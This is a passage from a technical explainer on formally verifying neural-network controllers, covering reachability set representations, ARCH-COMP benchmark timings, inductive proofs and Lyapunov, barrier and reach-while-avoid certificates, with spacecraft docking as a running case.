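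The arrival test is stricter than the property it proves. The property requires each run to reach the goal by the deadline, but the test requires all runs to be in the goal at the same step. A controller can therefore reach the goal on time in every run and still fail the test, if the faster runs leave the goal before the slower ones arrive.

### The approach example in boxes

The simplest set is a box, which has a separate range for each variable. In the approach example, the first box has $d$ between 3.5 and 5 and $v$ between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts controller A's next speed between −0.65 and 1. The upper end is too high because it combines the highest speed with the least braking, although A brakes hardest at the highest speed. This overestimate recurs at every later step, so the top speed in the box never falls below 1, and the lowest distance falls by 1 per step, from 3.5 to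 −0.5 after four steps.

Controller B produces the same five numbers. At step 4 both boxes reach past the wall, so the result is inconclusive for both controllers, even though A never comes closer than 1.685 in those four steps and B hits the wall. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write that an inconclusive result "carries no information", because it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones whose sets are too large.

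Better bounds on each decision help only over short horizons. Controller A's next speed is always the smaller of $v$ and $0.1d$, so the exact range after one step is 0 to 0.5. With exact bounds at every step, the lowest distance falls to 2.5 and then by 0.5 per step. It is 1.0 at step 4, which proves A safe for that horizon, but it reaches 0 at step 6 and the result is inconclusive again.

The fault now lies in the box itself. After one step it includes every combination of distances from 2.5 to 5 and speeds from 0 to 0.5. One of these is $d = 5$, $v = 0.5$, a state from which A doesn't brake. No craft can reach this state, since a craft still at 5 after one step must have started at rest. The box loses this correlation between distance and speed, so a speed of 0.5 remains in the box at every later step, and the calculation subtracts it from the lowest distance.

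### Two ways for errors to build up

Rotation causes a similar loss even when every calculation is exact. Suppose the true set is a square and the system turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides 1.41 times as long. If the tool then treats the whole box as reachable and turns it again, the sides grow by another factor of 1.41. After eight turns the true square is back where it started, but the box has sides 16 times as long. Smaller steps make this worse, and 360 turns of one degree make the sides about 480 times as long. Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and it matters for any machine that changes its heading.

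The controller also affects how fast the sets grow. Suppose that each step multiplies the width of the set by $\rho$ and adds a new error $e$. If $\rho = 0.9$, because the controller draws nearby states together, the accumulated error never exceeds $10e$. If $\rho = 1.1$, it passes $1{,}100e$ after 50 steps. Since $\rho$ includes any stretching that the method itself introduces, the computed sets can grow without limit even when the controller works well in simulation.

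In the navigation benchmark from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, verification time depends heavily on the controller. A robot starts in a square around the point (3, 3), 20 centimetres wide if the unit is metres, and must reach a square around the origin after 6 seconds without entering an obstacle on the way. The organisers provide two networks with the same architecture. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of uncertain inputs instead of single points. In the 2026 round, a tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Engineers who plan to verify a controller can therefore save a lot of effort by training it with verification in mind.

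### Shapes that preserve more than a box

A **zonotope** keeps linear relations between variables. It writes each variable as a weighted sum of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. The starting set of the approach example becomes

$$d_0 = 4.25 + 0.75a, \qquad v_0 = 0.5 + 0.5b,$$

and after one step the distance is $d_1 = 3.75 + 0.75a - 0.5b$. The unknown $b$ now appears in both the distance and the speed, which records that fast craft have moved closer to the wall. A zonotope can turn without any loss, so it avoids the wrapping effect for pure rotations. ReLUs cost it some precision. When a ReLU can be either active or inactive, the tool encloses its bent graph in a slanted strip and adds a new unknown for the position within the strip. For controller A this gives

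$$v_1 = 0.316 + 0.042a + 0.217b - 0.141c.$$

The list of unknowns grows with every uncertain neuron and every step, so tools occasionally merge the small terms, which loses some relations.

**Star sets** add linear constraints on the unknowns, so a tool can split a set where a ReLU switches and carry both halves forward exactly. Zonotopes don't allow this because half a zonotope is generally not a zonotope. However, the number of star sets can double with each uncertain ReLU, and finding the range of a single variable requires solving a linear program instead of computing a sum. The tool NNV uses star sets and can over-approximate to limit their number.

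Representing curved relations requires polynomials. CORA uses **polynomial zonotopes**, which let the set bend by allowing the shared unknowns to be multiplied together. A **Taylor model** expresses the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that covers the error. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models for the equations of motion and simpler linear methods for the network.

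Taylor polynomials are very accurate near the point they are built around but can fail badly further away. Xie and Alanwar trace this to places where a function blows up for complex inputs, even if it is smooth for all real ones. The function tanh blows up at a distance of $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ from zero, so a Taylor series around zero cannot cover inputs beyond 1.57, and adding terms makes the fit worse there. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function across a whole range. For the standard test function $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1, with polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range of values, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. On some closed loops, switching to Chebyshev polynomials turned an unknown result into a proof. The switch makes no difference if the system contains only sums and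 products.

**Polyhedral enclosures** replace the curved parts of the equations of motion with flat pieces. OVERT does this for functions of one variable and OvertPoly for functions of several. Both compute a lower and an upper value at each point of a grid, then join neighbouring points to form lower and upper bounds on the function. They then encode the dynamics and the network as a single optimisation problem, with a binary variable for each flat piece and each ReLU. The combined problem captures how all the parts depend on each other, which makes the resulting bounds tight, but the binary variables limit how large it can be. This encoding also excludes networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

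### Tracing a bound back to the start

A tool can preserve relations across time as well, by expressing a bound at step 4 in terms of the state at step 0. Controller A's next speed is never more than a tenth of the current distance, so $v_{t+1} \le 0.1d_t$. Applying this from the last step backwards gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
d_4 = d_3 - v_3 &\ge d_3 - 0.1d_2 = 0.9d_2 - v_2 \\
&\ge 0.9d_2 - 0.1d_1 = 0.8d_1 - 0.9v_1 \\
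&\ge 0.8d_1 - 0.09d_0 = 0.71d_0 - 0.8v_0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The smallest value over the starting set is $0.71 \times 3.5 - 0.8 = 1.685$, which is the true minimum. The bound is exact here because the craft that gets closest brakes at each of these decisions. Usually the bound is still somewhat loose, but no longer because it pairs one craft's speed with another's position.

The table shows the lowest distance that each method computes for controller A.

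| Step | Boxes, interval arithmetic | Boxes, exact one-step bounds | Zonotopes | Bounds traced to the start | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.87 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.685 | 1.685 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.495 | 1.495 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Zonotopes begin behind the exact boxes, because their strip around the ReLU is loose, and overtake them at step 4.

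For controller B, the same backward calculation gives $d_4 \ge 0.5d_0 - 2v_0$, which is −0.25 at $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$. A negative lower bound suggests where to look for a collision but does not prove that one occurs. Simulating from that starting state produces the crash.

### Splitting the starting set

An engineer can also split the starting set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Even plain interval arithmetic then proves controller A safe for four steps. The lowest distance is 1.5 for speeds from 0 to 0.5, 0.5 for speeds from 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.25 for speeds from 0.75 to 1. Splitting cannot prove controller B safe, because at least one piece will always contain a starting state that leads to hitting the wall.

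Splitting the starting set works with any set shape, and different processors can handle different pieces. However, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables split. Cutting each variable into ten parts gives 100 pieces for two variables and a million for six. Tools therefore split only where it helps. In the competition, CROWN-Reach cut the starting set of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, into 1,024 pieces along four of its twelve variables. For the navigation robot, it needed 640 pieces with the ordinary network and 25 with the other network.

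Splitting may still leave many pieces undecided. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work by Cai, Fan and Bak on a car that brakes for a stopped obstacle using a network that takes images as input. Cai and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, ran up to 5,000 simulations in each to find failures, and tried to prove the remaining cells safe. For 3,868 cells, they found neither a failure nor a proof of safety.

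Elementary physics is enough to prove some of these cells safe without analyzing the network. The car's network cannot command a negative braking force, and drag slows the car even when the brakes are off. If the car would stop before the obstacle with its brakes off, the cell is safe whatever the network does.

### How CLIPPER combines these methods

CLIPPER (Akinwande et al., September 2026) combines polyhedral enclosures with the fast bounding methods that network verifiers use. It represents the whole horizon as one graph, with a copy of the network and a copy of the equations of motion for each step, so linear bounds can pass through both in the same way.

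A polyhedral enclosure has many flat pieces, but the bounding method requires a single flat floor and a single flat ceiling. CLIPPER therefore fits one plane below all the grid values and one above them, and tunes the slopes of both. Air drag, for example, grows with the square of speed $v$. On a grid with speeds 0, 1 and 2, the enclosure's ceiling has the values 0, 1 and 4, and its floor lies 0.25 lower. With a slope of 2, the best single ceiling is $2v$ and the best single floor is $2v - 1.25$, a gap of 1.25. If CLIPPER cuts the range at $v = 1$ and fits each half separately, the gap shrinks to 0.25. Working with a wide gap takes little computation, and CLIPPER narrows the gap only where the proof requires it.

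CLIPPER then runs branch-and-bound on the whole graph. It can split a subproblem by dividing the range of a neuron's input, as network verifiers do, or the range of a state variable at any step. Splitting states after the starting step is new. It chooses by using gradients to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. On the competition benchmarks, it always split states. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the equations of motion. In one network with 500 neurons, only seven could switch between active and inactive on the first pass.

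By default, CLIPPER computes a box for each step by finding a lower and an upper bound for every variable. Docking has four variables and 40 steps, so this requires solving 320 bounding problems. If a box fails the comparison with the unsafe region or the goal, the tool recomputes the box with bounds traced back to the start.

Akinwande and colleagues compared letting the tool split sets at later steps with letting it split only the starting set, allowing 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at later steps made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for a wheeled vehicle and 1.7 times smaller for attitude control, but increased running times by 15 to 25%.

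### Results in discrete time

The researchers ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from nine of the systems in the 2025 competition. The results apply to discrete time, where the state jumps from one control step to the next. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, but in four of those the property is false and "solved" only means the tool finished computing the sets. The table leaves out those four and shows how many seconds each tool needed for a proof on the remaining eight. A cross marks an inconclusive result, and a dash marks a problem the tool cannot handle.

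| Problem | Variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | × | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | × | 562 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | × | × | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | × | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 865 | 265 | × | × | – |
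| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | × | × | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | × | × | × | × | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | × | × | × | × | – |

OVERTVerify, the sixth tool, proved the same three problems as OvertPoly and took longer on each.

CLIPPER proved six properties and CORA proved five, a smaller lead than CLIPPER has in the count of solved problems. CORA was also much faster on the wheeled vehicle and the navigation robot. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to CLIPPER's use of boxes, which grow whenever the heading turns, while CORA's shapes can turn with it. CLIPPER's clearest gain is over the older tools that use polyhedral enclosures, as it cut the time for the cart from 562 seconds to 0.7 seconds. It also accepts networks with any activation function.

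Attitude control is the problem closest to a real satellite. The body's state consists of three rotation rates and three orientation parameters. A network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid units sets three torques every 0.1 seconds. The property to verify is that the body does not enter a certain box of rates and orientations within 3 seconds. A satellite operator would require the body to reach a chosen orientation, but this property does not.

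The starting set is also tiny, with each of the six variables spanning only 0.01. Covering the range from −1 to 1 in every variable would take $200^6$, or 64 trillion, boxes of that size. At 3.5 seconds per box, the proofs would take about seven million years on one machine. Larger boxes might also pass, which would greatly reduce the number needed, but the benchmark does not test them.

### Results in continuous time

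The competition itself uses continuous time. The network still acts at fixed intervals, but the tools must also enclose the motion between actions. Sasaki and colleagues report these times in seconds for 2026. A cross again marks an inconclusive result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 412 | 135 | × |
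| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | × |
| Spacecraft docking | × | no result | × |

The previous round had much the same outcome. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, report that CORA proved the attitude property in 3.4 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 3.5 and JuliaReach in 5.7. The result for immrax is unclear because the property is marked as false in the results table but described as verified in the text. In any case, immrax solves a different problem, since it assumes the network updates its command continuously.

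Continuous-time and discrete-time results can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tools. In continuous time, CORA and CROWN-Reach each prove seven of the eight properties in the discrete-time table, all except docking. In discrete time, CORA proves five and CROWN-Reach one. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it, but they kept the settings its developers had chosen for continuous time. Their comparison supports ranking CLIPPER first only in discrete time.

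Three properties that several tools have proved in continuous time, one about a pendulum and two about the cart, are false in the discrete version. The discrete version is a slightly different system because it moves the state in a straight line during each step, at the speed it had when the step began. An engineer who reads that a tool has verified a benchmark therefore needs to know which version the tool used.

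### Why docking remains unsolved

No tool in either round of the competition proved that the docking controller obeys its speed limit for 40 seconds from the full starting set, and neither did CLIPPER. This is surprising at first because the equations of motion are linear, there are only four variables, and simulated runs show no violation.

Sasaki and colleagues blame the speed limit, the only curved property in the competition. The numbers support part of this explanation. The fastest permitted starting speed is only 0.007 m/s below the lowest limit in the starting set, so a tool that works with boxes has at most that much margin before the first command, and almost any error in the speed uses it up.

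The curved limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" on this benchmark, and the shape of the property does not affect how fast the set grows. The controller has two layers of 256 tanh units, and the starting positions cover an area of 36 by 36 metres, so CORA has to enclose the network's commands over a wide range of inputs at every step.

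JuliaReach did verify the same network on an easier version of the problem, with the same starting positions but starting speeds of at most 0.14 m/s along each axis instead of 0.28. The analysis took about two seconds. Halving the maximum starting speeds raises the initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205 m/s, which probably explains much of the success. The proof does not cover a craft that arrives at 0.2 m/s along one axis, which the original benchmark allows.

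Splitting the full set into smaller pieces could in principle extend the proof to all of it. Pieces one metre wide in position and 0.01 m/s wide in velocity would number about four million. At two seconds each, checking them would take three months on one processor, or a day on a hundred. Pieces of this size might not all pass, since those at the fastest corner would still start with almost no margin.

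### How long a horizon the sets can cover

Most of these benchmarks last between 10 and 50 control steps. In the longest, a cart must balance a pole for 10 seconds with a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps. Only CORA proved this property in 2026. It took 227 seconds, and the proof covers a starting set with 40% of the intended width in each of the four variables, or about 2.6% of the intended volume.

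At that pace, CORA would take about 36 minutes to cover the 4,700 commands between two of InnoCube's radio contacts, whereas the search for failing runs on Aurora stalled at nine steps. The main obstacle to a long horizon is now keeping the sets small for all 4,700 steps, rather than computing time. The sets stay small only if the controller shrinks them faster than the method enlarges them.

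## Proofs that hold beyond the horizon

A proof that covers $N$ steps does not cover step $N+1$. Under controller B, a craft that starts at distance 5 with a speed of 0.01 does not hit the wall until step 500.

Reachability analysis can occasionally produce a proof that holds beyond the horizon. If a computed set lies entirely inside an earlier one, every later state stays within the sets already computed, and the proof holds forever. This never happens for controller A, because the lowest distance in its sets keeps falling. Engineers therefore usually look for a suitable region directly.

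### A region that no run leaves

Proof by induction needs a region $R$ of states that contains every start, excludes every unsafe state and is never left:

$$X_0 \subseteq R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing, \qquad x \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x)) \in R.$$

If every state in $R$ leads to another state in $R$, a run that starts in $R$ stays there at every later step. The verifier only has to search for a state in $R$ whose next state lies outside it, which takes a single copy of the network. A proof for unlimited time can therefore need less computation than a proof for ten steps, if someone can find such a region.

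For controller A, the region $d > 0$, $0 \le v \le d/3$ works:

- **It contains every start.** The starting speed is at most 1, and even at the nearest start the region allows 3.5/3 = 1.17.
- **It excludes the wall**, because $d > 0$.
- **No run leaves it.** The next distance is $d - v$, which is at least $2d/3$ and so still positive. The next speed is the smaller of $v$ and $0.1d$, so it lies between 0 and $0.1d$. The region allows a third of the next distance, which is at least $0.22d$.

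Controller A therefore never hits the wall, however long the run.

Controller B brakes only when the speed exceeds half the distance, so it never brakes in this region, and the speed stays the same while the distance shrinks. From $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$, the next state is $d = 2.5$, $v = 1$, but the region allows a speed of only 0.83 there. Leaving the region usually means only that the engineer chose the wrong region, but no region can work for controller B. Any region that contains this starting state and that the system never leaves must contain the whole run, including the collision at step 4.

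The engineer has to choose the region carefully even when the controller is safe. The condition $d > 0$ holds at every step of every run under controller A, but it fails as an inductive region because it includes states such as $d = 1$, $v = 2$, from which the craft immediately hits the wall. No run from the permitted starts reaches that state, but an inductive proof has to cover every state in the region, whether or not a run can reach it. The engineer therefore has to add a speed limit that excludes such states. For controller A, any limit between about 0.29 and 0.88 times the distance works.

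### Induction over several steps

With k-induction, the verifier may assume more about the past. To prove that a property $P$ holds at every step, it checks two things:

$$P(x_0), \dots, P(x_{k-1}) \ \text{ for every run from } X_0,$$

$$P(x_t), \dots, P(x_{t+k-1}) \;\Rightarrow\; P(x_{t+k}) \ \text{ for every run of } k \text{ steps, wherever it begins}.$$

The first line is a bounded search. The second extends the result one step at a time, and it applies at every time step because its runs may begin in any state. A larger $k$ excludes more of the states that no real run visits, but the query must include $k$ copies of the network.

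A larger $k$ does not always help. For controller A and the property $d > 0$, the proof fails with $k = 2$ because a start at $d = 1$, $v = 0.95$ gives distances of 1, 0.05 and −0.05. It fails with $k = 3$ because at a speed of 0.89 the distance is positive at three states and negative at the fourth. For every $k$, some speed just above 0.887 times the distance delays the crash long enough to make the proof fail. With the speed condition from the inductive region, the proof succeeds with $k = 1$.

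Induction can also prove that the craft reaches its goal. The engineer needs a ranking function, a quantity that falls by at least a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ at each step while the craft is outside the goal, and that cannot fall forever. In the approach example, suppose the goal is to come within a distance of 1 and the starting speed is at least 0.1. While the distance exceeds 1, controller A never brakes below a speed of 0.1, so the distance falls by at least 0.1 per step. From a distance of at most 5, the craft arrives within 40 steps. The argument does not apply to a craft that starts at rest, because that craft never arrives.

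A vehicle may have to move away from its goal before it can approach. A docking craft drifting away from the chief at 0.2 m/s needs 2.4 seconds of full thrust to stop, and is back where it started after 4.8 seconds. It is closer to the chief than at the start only from the fifth step onwards. With k-induction, the engineer can require the distance to fall within $k$ steps instead of at every step.

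### Functions that certify safety and arrival

A certificate replaces the region with a function that gives each state a number. Control engineers have used two kinds for decades.

A **Lyapunov function** behaves like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction, which drains away until the pendulum hangs still. Li and colleagues give the conditions for a closed loop $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$ that should settle at a state $x^*$:

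$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ elsewhere}, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x).$$

With $\kappa = 0.1$, the value falls by at least 10% per step and is below 1% of its starting value after 50 steps. The state gets arbitrarily close to $x^*$ but may never reach it.

These conditions seldom hold everywhere, and verifiers such as α,β-CROWN take a box of states as input, whereas the states with $V(x) < \rho$ form a curved region. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier check that every state in a box passes at least one of two tests. Either $V(x) \ge \rho$, in which case the proof does not cover that state, or $V$ falls as required and the next state is still in the box. Requiring $V$ to fall across the whole box would often make verification fail even when a valid certificate exists.

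A **barrier function** proves that a system stays safe, but not that it reaches its goal. The function is negative at every starting state, non-negative at every unsafe state, and never goes from negative to non-negative in one step. For controller A, $3v - d$ is a barrier function. It is at most −0.5 over the starting set and at least 0 at the wall, and the calculation for the inductive region shows that it stays negative.

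For docking, the certificate has to combine the two. Mandal, Amir and colleagues call the result a reach-while-avoid certificate. For constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it must satisfy

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(x) &\le \beta && \text{for every start } x \in X_0,\\
V(x) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every unsafe state } x \in U,\\
V(x) - V(g(x)) &\ge \varepsilon && \text{for every } x \notin G \text{ with } V(x) \le \beta.
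\end{aligned}
$$

Along a run, $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and only falls until the run reaches the goal, so the run cannot enter an unsafe state. If $V$ has a lowest value $\gamma$, it can fall by $\varepsilon$ at most $(\beta - \gamma)/\varepsilon$ times, so the run must reach the goal within that many steps. These conditions do not cover what happens after arrival, so they suit docking, where the run ends, but not a robot that has to stay at a charging station.

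According to a standard theorem that Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, restate, a system is safe if and only if some barrier certificate exists for it. A failed search therefore does not show that the controller is unsafe. The theorem does not provide the function either, and for most vehicles nobody can write one down by hand. The usual remedy is to train a second neural network to be the certificate:

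1. Train the controller with reinforcement learning.
2. Train the certificate on sampled states, usually adjusting the controller as well, until no sample violates the conditions.
3. Have a verifier search all states, not just the samples, for a violation.
4. If it finds one, add points near it to the training data and return to step 2.

The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation exists. Only this last check has to be trustworthy, so it does not matter how training found the function, just as with the guessed limit $d/3$.

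### A docking controller redesigned for proof

Two 2024 studies by overlapping teams applied both approaches to the docking benchmark. The original controller had two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and was trained on starting points up to 150 metres away. Mandal, Newell and colleagues found that verifying this network was slow and, in many regions, produced counterexamples for every $k$ they tried. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest about 0.7 metres from the chief, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

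They changed the controller to make a proof easier to find, an approach they call design for verification. They shrank the hidden layers to 20 units and the starting radius to 5 metres, and replaced tanh with ReLU, which their verifier Marabou supports. They removed the craft's speed and its speed limit from the inputs because both involve square roots. The new reward measured distance as $|p_x| + |p_y|$, which is linear apart from the signs and matches the quantity in the proof. From the same start near the chief, the retrained craft flew almost straight to it.

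The proof does not require the distance to fall every time. After $k$ steps, either the distance or the speed must have dropped:

$$|p_x'| + |p_y'| < |p_x| + |p_y| - \varepsilon \quad \text{or} \quad |v_x'| + |v_y'| < |v_x| + |v_y| - \varepsilon.$$

The craft must at some point move closer to the chief, because otherwise its speed would have to fall by $\varepsilon$ again and again until it was negative, which is impossible.

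Along each axis, Mandal, Newell and colleagues checked positions up to 25 metres from the chief and speeds up to 0.2 m/s. They began with 25 regions, split those that timed out, and ended with 71, all of which Marabou verified. The value of $k$ ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the goal were the hardest. Together the 71 successful proofs took just under four hours.

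This does not prove that the craft will dock. The argument also applies the property repeatedly, so it holds only if the craft stays within the region the team checked. The 71 proofs do not establish that it stays there.

Reachability methods failed on the same problem. The team could not find a chain of sets that ended inside the goal when working forwards, or compute large enough sets of states certain to reach the goal when working backwards from it. They also divided the state space into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second. This would have proved that every run reaches the goal if the arrows had formed no loops and never led outside the grid. But the arrows formed loops, even with smaller cells, and every cell had a path leading out of the grid.

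Most of the trouble came from speeds near zero. One state in a cell may lead to a neighbouring cell, and a different state in that neighbour may lead back, so the arrows between cells form a loop that no single craft follows. A switch to polar coordinates, which would have made the distance a single variable, failed because the equations of motion became too complicated for the verifier.

### Filtering and chaining certificates

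Mandal, Amir and colleagues used certificates to prove that the craft would arrive as well as obey the speed limit. Their controller had two layers of 20 ReLUs, and the certificate network had two layers of 30. The craft started at rest in a square around the chief and had to reach the docking square without breaking the speed limit or straying more than one metre beyond the starting square.

A certificate network that had to learn all three conditions almost never passed. The team's first improvement, filtering, removes two of the network's tasks. Simple tests on the state identify the goal and the unsafe region, so the program assigns a fixed value of −10 to goal states and 1.2 to unsafe states, and calls the network only for the rest. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction.

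The approach example shows how much this simplifies the search. Let $V = d$ for every state outside the goal with $0.1 \le v \le d/3$, $V = 0$ in the goal, and $V = 10$ everywhere else. With $\beta = 5$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this $V$ is a valid certificate for controller A from starting speeds of at least 0.1. Without the fixed values, $V = d$ would fail because it is lowest at the wall, where it should be highest.

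The other improvement is to chain certificates. The first controller and certificate cover a small square around the chief. A second pair covers a larger square, but its controller only has to bring the craft to a state that the first certificate covers. Further pairs extend the coverage outwards in the same way. A simple onboard program switches from one controller to the next.

The table gives the number of successful trials out of five and the average time of the successful ones, with a limit of 12 hours per trial.

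| Starting square | Plain certificate | Filtered | Filtered and chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 h | 5 of 5, 1.4 h | – |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 h | – |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 h | 5 of 5, 2.6 h (2 stages) |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 h (2 stages) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 h (3 stages) |
| ±11 m | – | – | 5 of 5, 7.7 h (5 stages) |

The chained figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The success rate covers only the last stage, and the reported time is the average for that stage plus the fastest run of each earlier stage. The chain for ±11 metres starts from the ±3 metre certificate, for which three of five trials failed. A team that ran its trials one after another would need much longer than 7.7 hours.

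The trials also show why the verifier is necessary. For the ±2 metre square, each of the five filtered runs needed at least three rounds of training and checking. At least twice in each run, the certificate satisfied all the training samples but the verifier still found a violation.

### What the simplification costs

Neither study compares the docking time or fuel use of its verified controllers with those of the original, so these results don't show how much performance the redesign sacrificed. Simulations by Mandal, Amir and colleagues suggest that a small network need not be slow. Before any certificate training, a network with two layers of 16 units docked in 50 steps on average, and one with two layers of 200 units took 51. Staying within the speed limit showed no clear relationship to network size. Networks with 16 units per layer did so in 30% of runs, compared with 5% for 32 units,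 100% for 64 and 92% for 200.

The largest certified square covers 484 square metres, less than 1% of the area of the original 150-metre circle, and the proof assumes that the craft starts there at rest. Another controller, which these proofs do not cover, must first bring the craft to a standstill within 11 metres of the chief along each axis. That may be acceptable for a mission that uses conventional guidance until the last few metres, but it is not acceptable for one that relies on a single network to fly the whole approach.

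The chained controller is also more complex than its parts. The craft has to carry five control networks. It also has to carry certificates and evaluate them in flight, because it switches networks when it reaches a state that the next certificate covers.

Finally, the certificate guarantees that the craft will arrive, but not that it will arrive soon. The value must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ at each step, and $\varepsilon$ was only $10^{-7}$, so the proof allows ten million steps, or 116 days at one command per second, for each unit the value can fall before the goal. The team trained for a fall of about $10^{-4}$ on the samples, and the craft almost certainly docks far sooner. Still, an operator with a deadline would need a certificate with a larger $\varepsilon$ or a separate bounded proof.

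### Larger certificates in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to certify larger regions or larger networks. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) relaxes the Lyapunov condition much as k-induction relaxes an inductive region. The Lyapunov function's value may rise for a step as long as a weighted combination of its next few values falls. The paper tests this on a pendulum, a path-following task and a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The certified regions were consistently larger, but verification took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states instead of one.

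Another line of work changes how the networks are trained. Li and colleagues note that repeatedly retraining on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. They prefer certified training, which computes the verifier's bound on each part of the state space and adjusts the weights to improve it. For the planar drone, this produced a model they could verify five times as fast.

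The competition benchmark on drone stability, in which α,β-CROWN settled all 80 queries, uses networks trained this way. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, and each covers only the states where the certificate lies between two values.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verified neural network certificates, the largest of which had three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 tanh units. Verifying that one took 145 seconds on an old consumer graphics card, while dReal, a general-purpose solver, timed out. On two smaller certificates that both methods could prove, their method was more than 300 times as fast. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and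 required checking three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units, so network size was not the main difficulty.

A control barrier function must meet the condition that *some* permitted command keeps the system safe. Proving this does not show that a particular neural controller chooses that command, and the proof would hold even if a craft's controller never braked. Engineers use these functions in filters that correct a controller's commands. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) works toward the same kind of guarantee by approximating the largest set of states from which suitable commands can satisfy all constraints forever.

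Alavi and colleagues certified the safety of by far the largest system, a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, in 2026. They needed only a simulator, not the equations of motion. Their method depends on the system being monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The verifier can then divide the state space into cells and check only the extreme corners of each one. Under mild assumptions about this division, the number of simulator runs grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

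Traffic networks are often monotone, but a vehicle that brakes for obstacles usually is not. In the approach example, a craft closer to the wall brakes harder and can end up slower than one further away, which breaks the order that monotonicity requires. Reversing the sign of either variable does not help. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and that analysis tools often carry over. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a docking controller at a comparable scale.

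### Checking a network against a proved envelope

A certificate has to be found anew for each controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this by separating the physics from the network. An engineer first proves that a control envelope, the set of commands allowed in each state, is safe. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving statements about programs that control physical systems, including how those systems move continuously between commands. A verifier then checks that the network always stays within the envelope.

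For the approach example, a suitable envelope requires the next speed to be between zero and a third of the next distance:

$$-v \;\le\; u \;\le\; \frac{d - v}{3} - v.$$

Any controller that obeys this rule stays in the region $d > 0$, $0 \le v \le d/3$ forever, by the same argument as for controller A. At $d = 3.5$, $v = 1$, the rule allows changes of speed between −1 and −0.167. Controller A passes because its output of −0.65 is in this range, while controller B fails with an output of 0. If the engineer retrains the network, the proof about the physics still holds, and the engineer only has to repeat the check of a single decision.

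The check covers every state in the region, not just the starting set. The rule usually contains products of variables, which ordinary network verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool that bounds these products above and below with linear functions, runs a standard verifier, and then tests each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. They proved that this procedure always gives the right answer for ReLU networks and polynomial rules.

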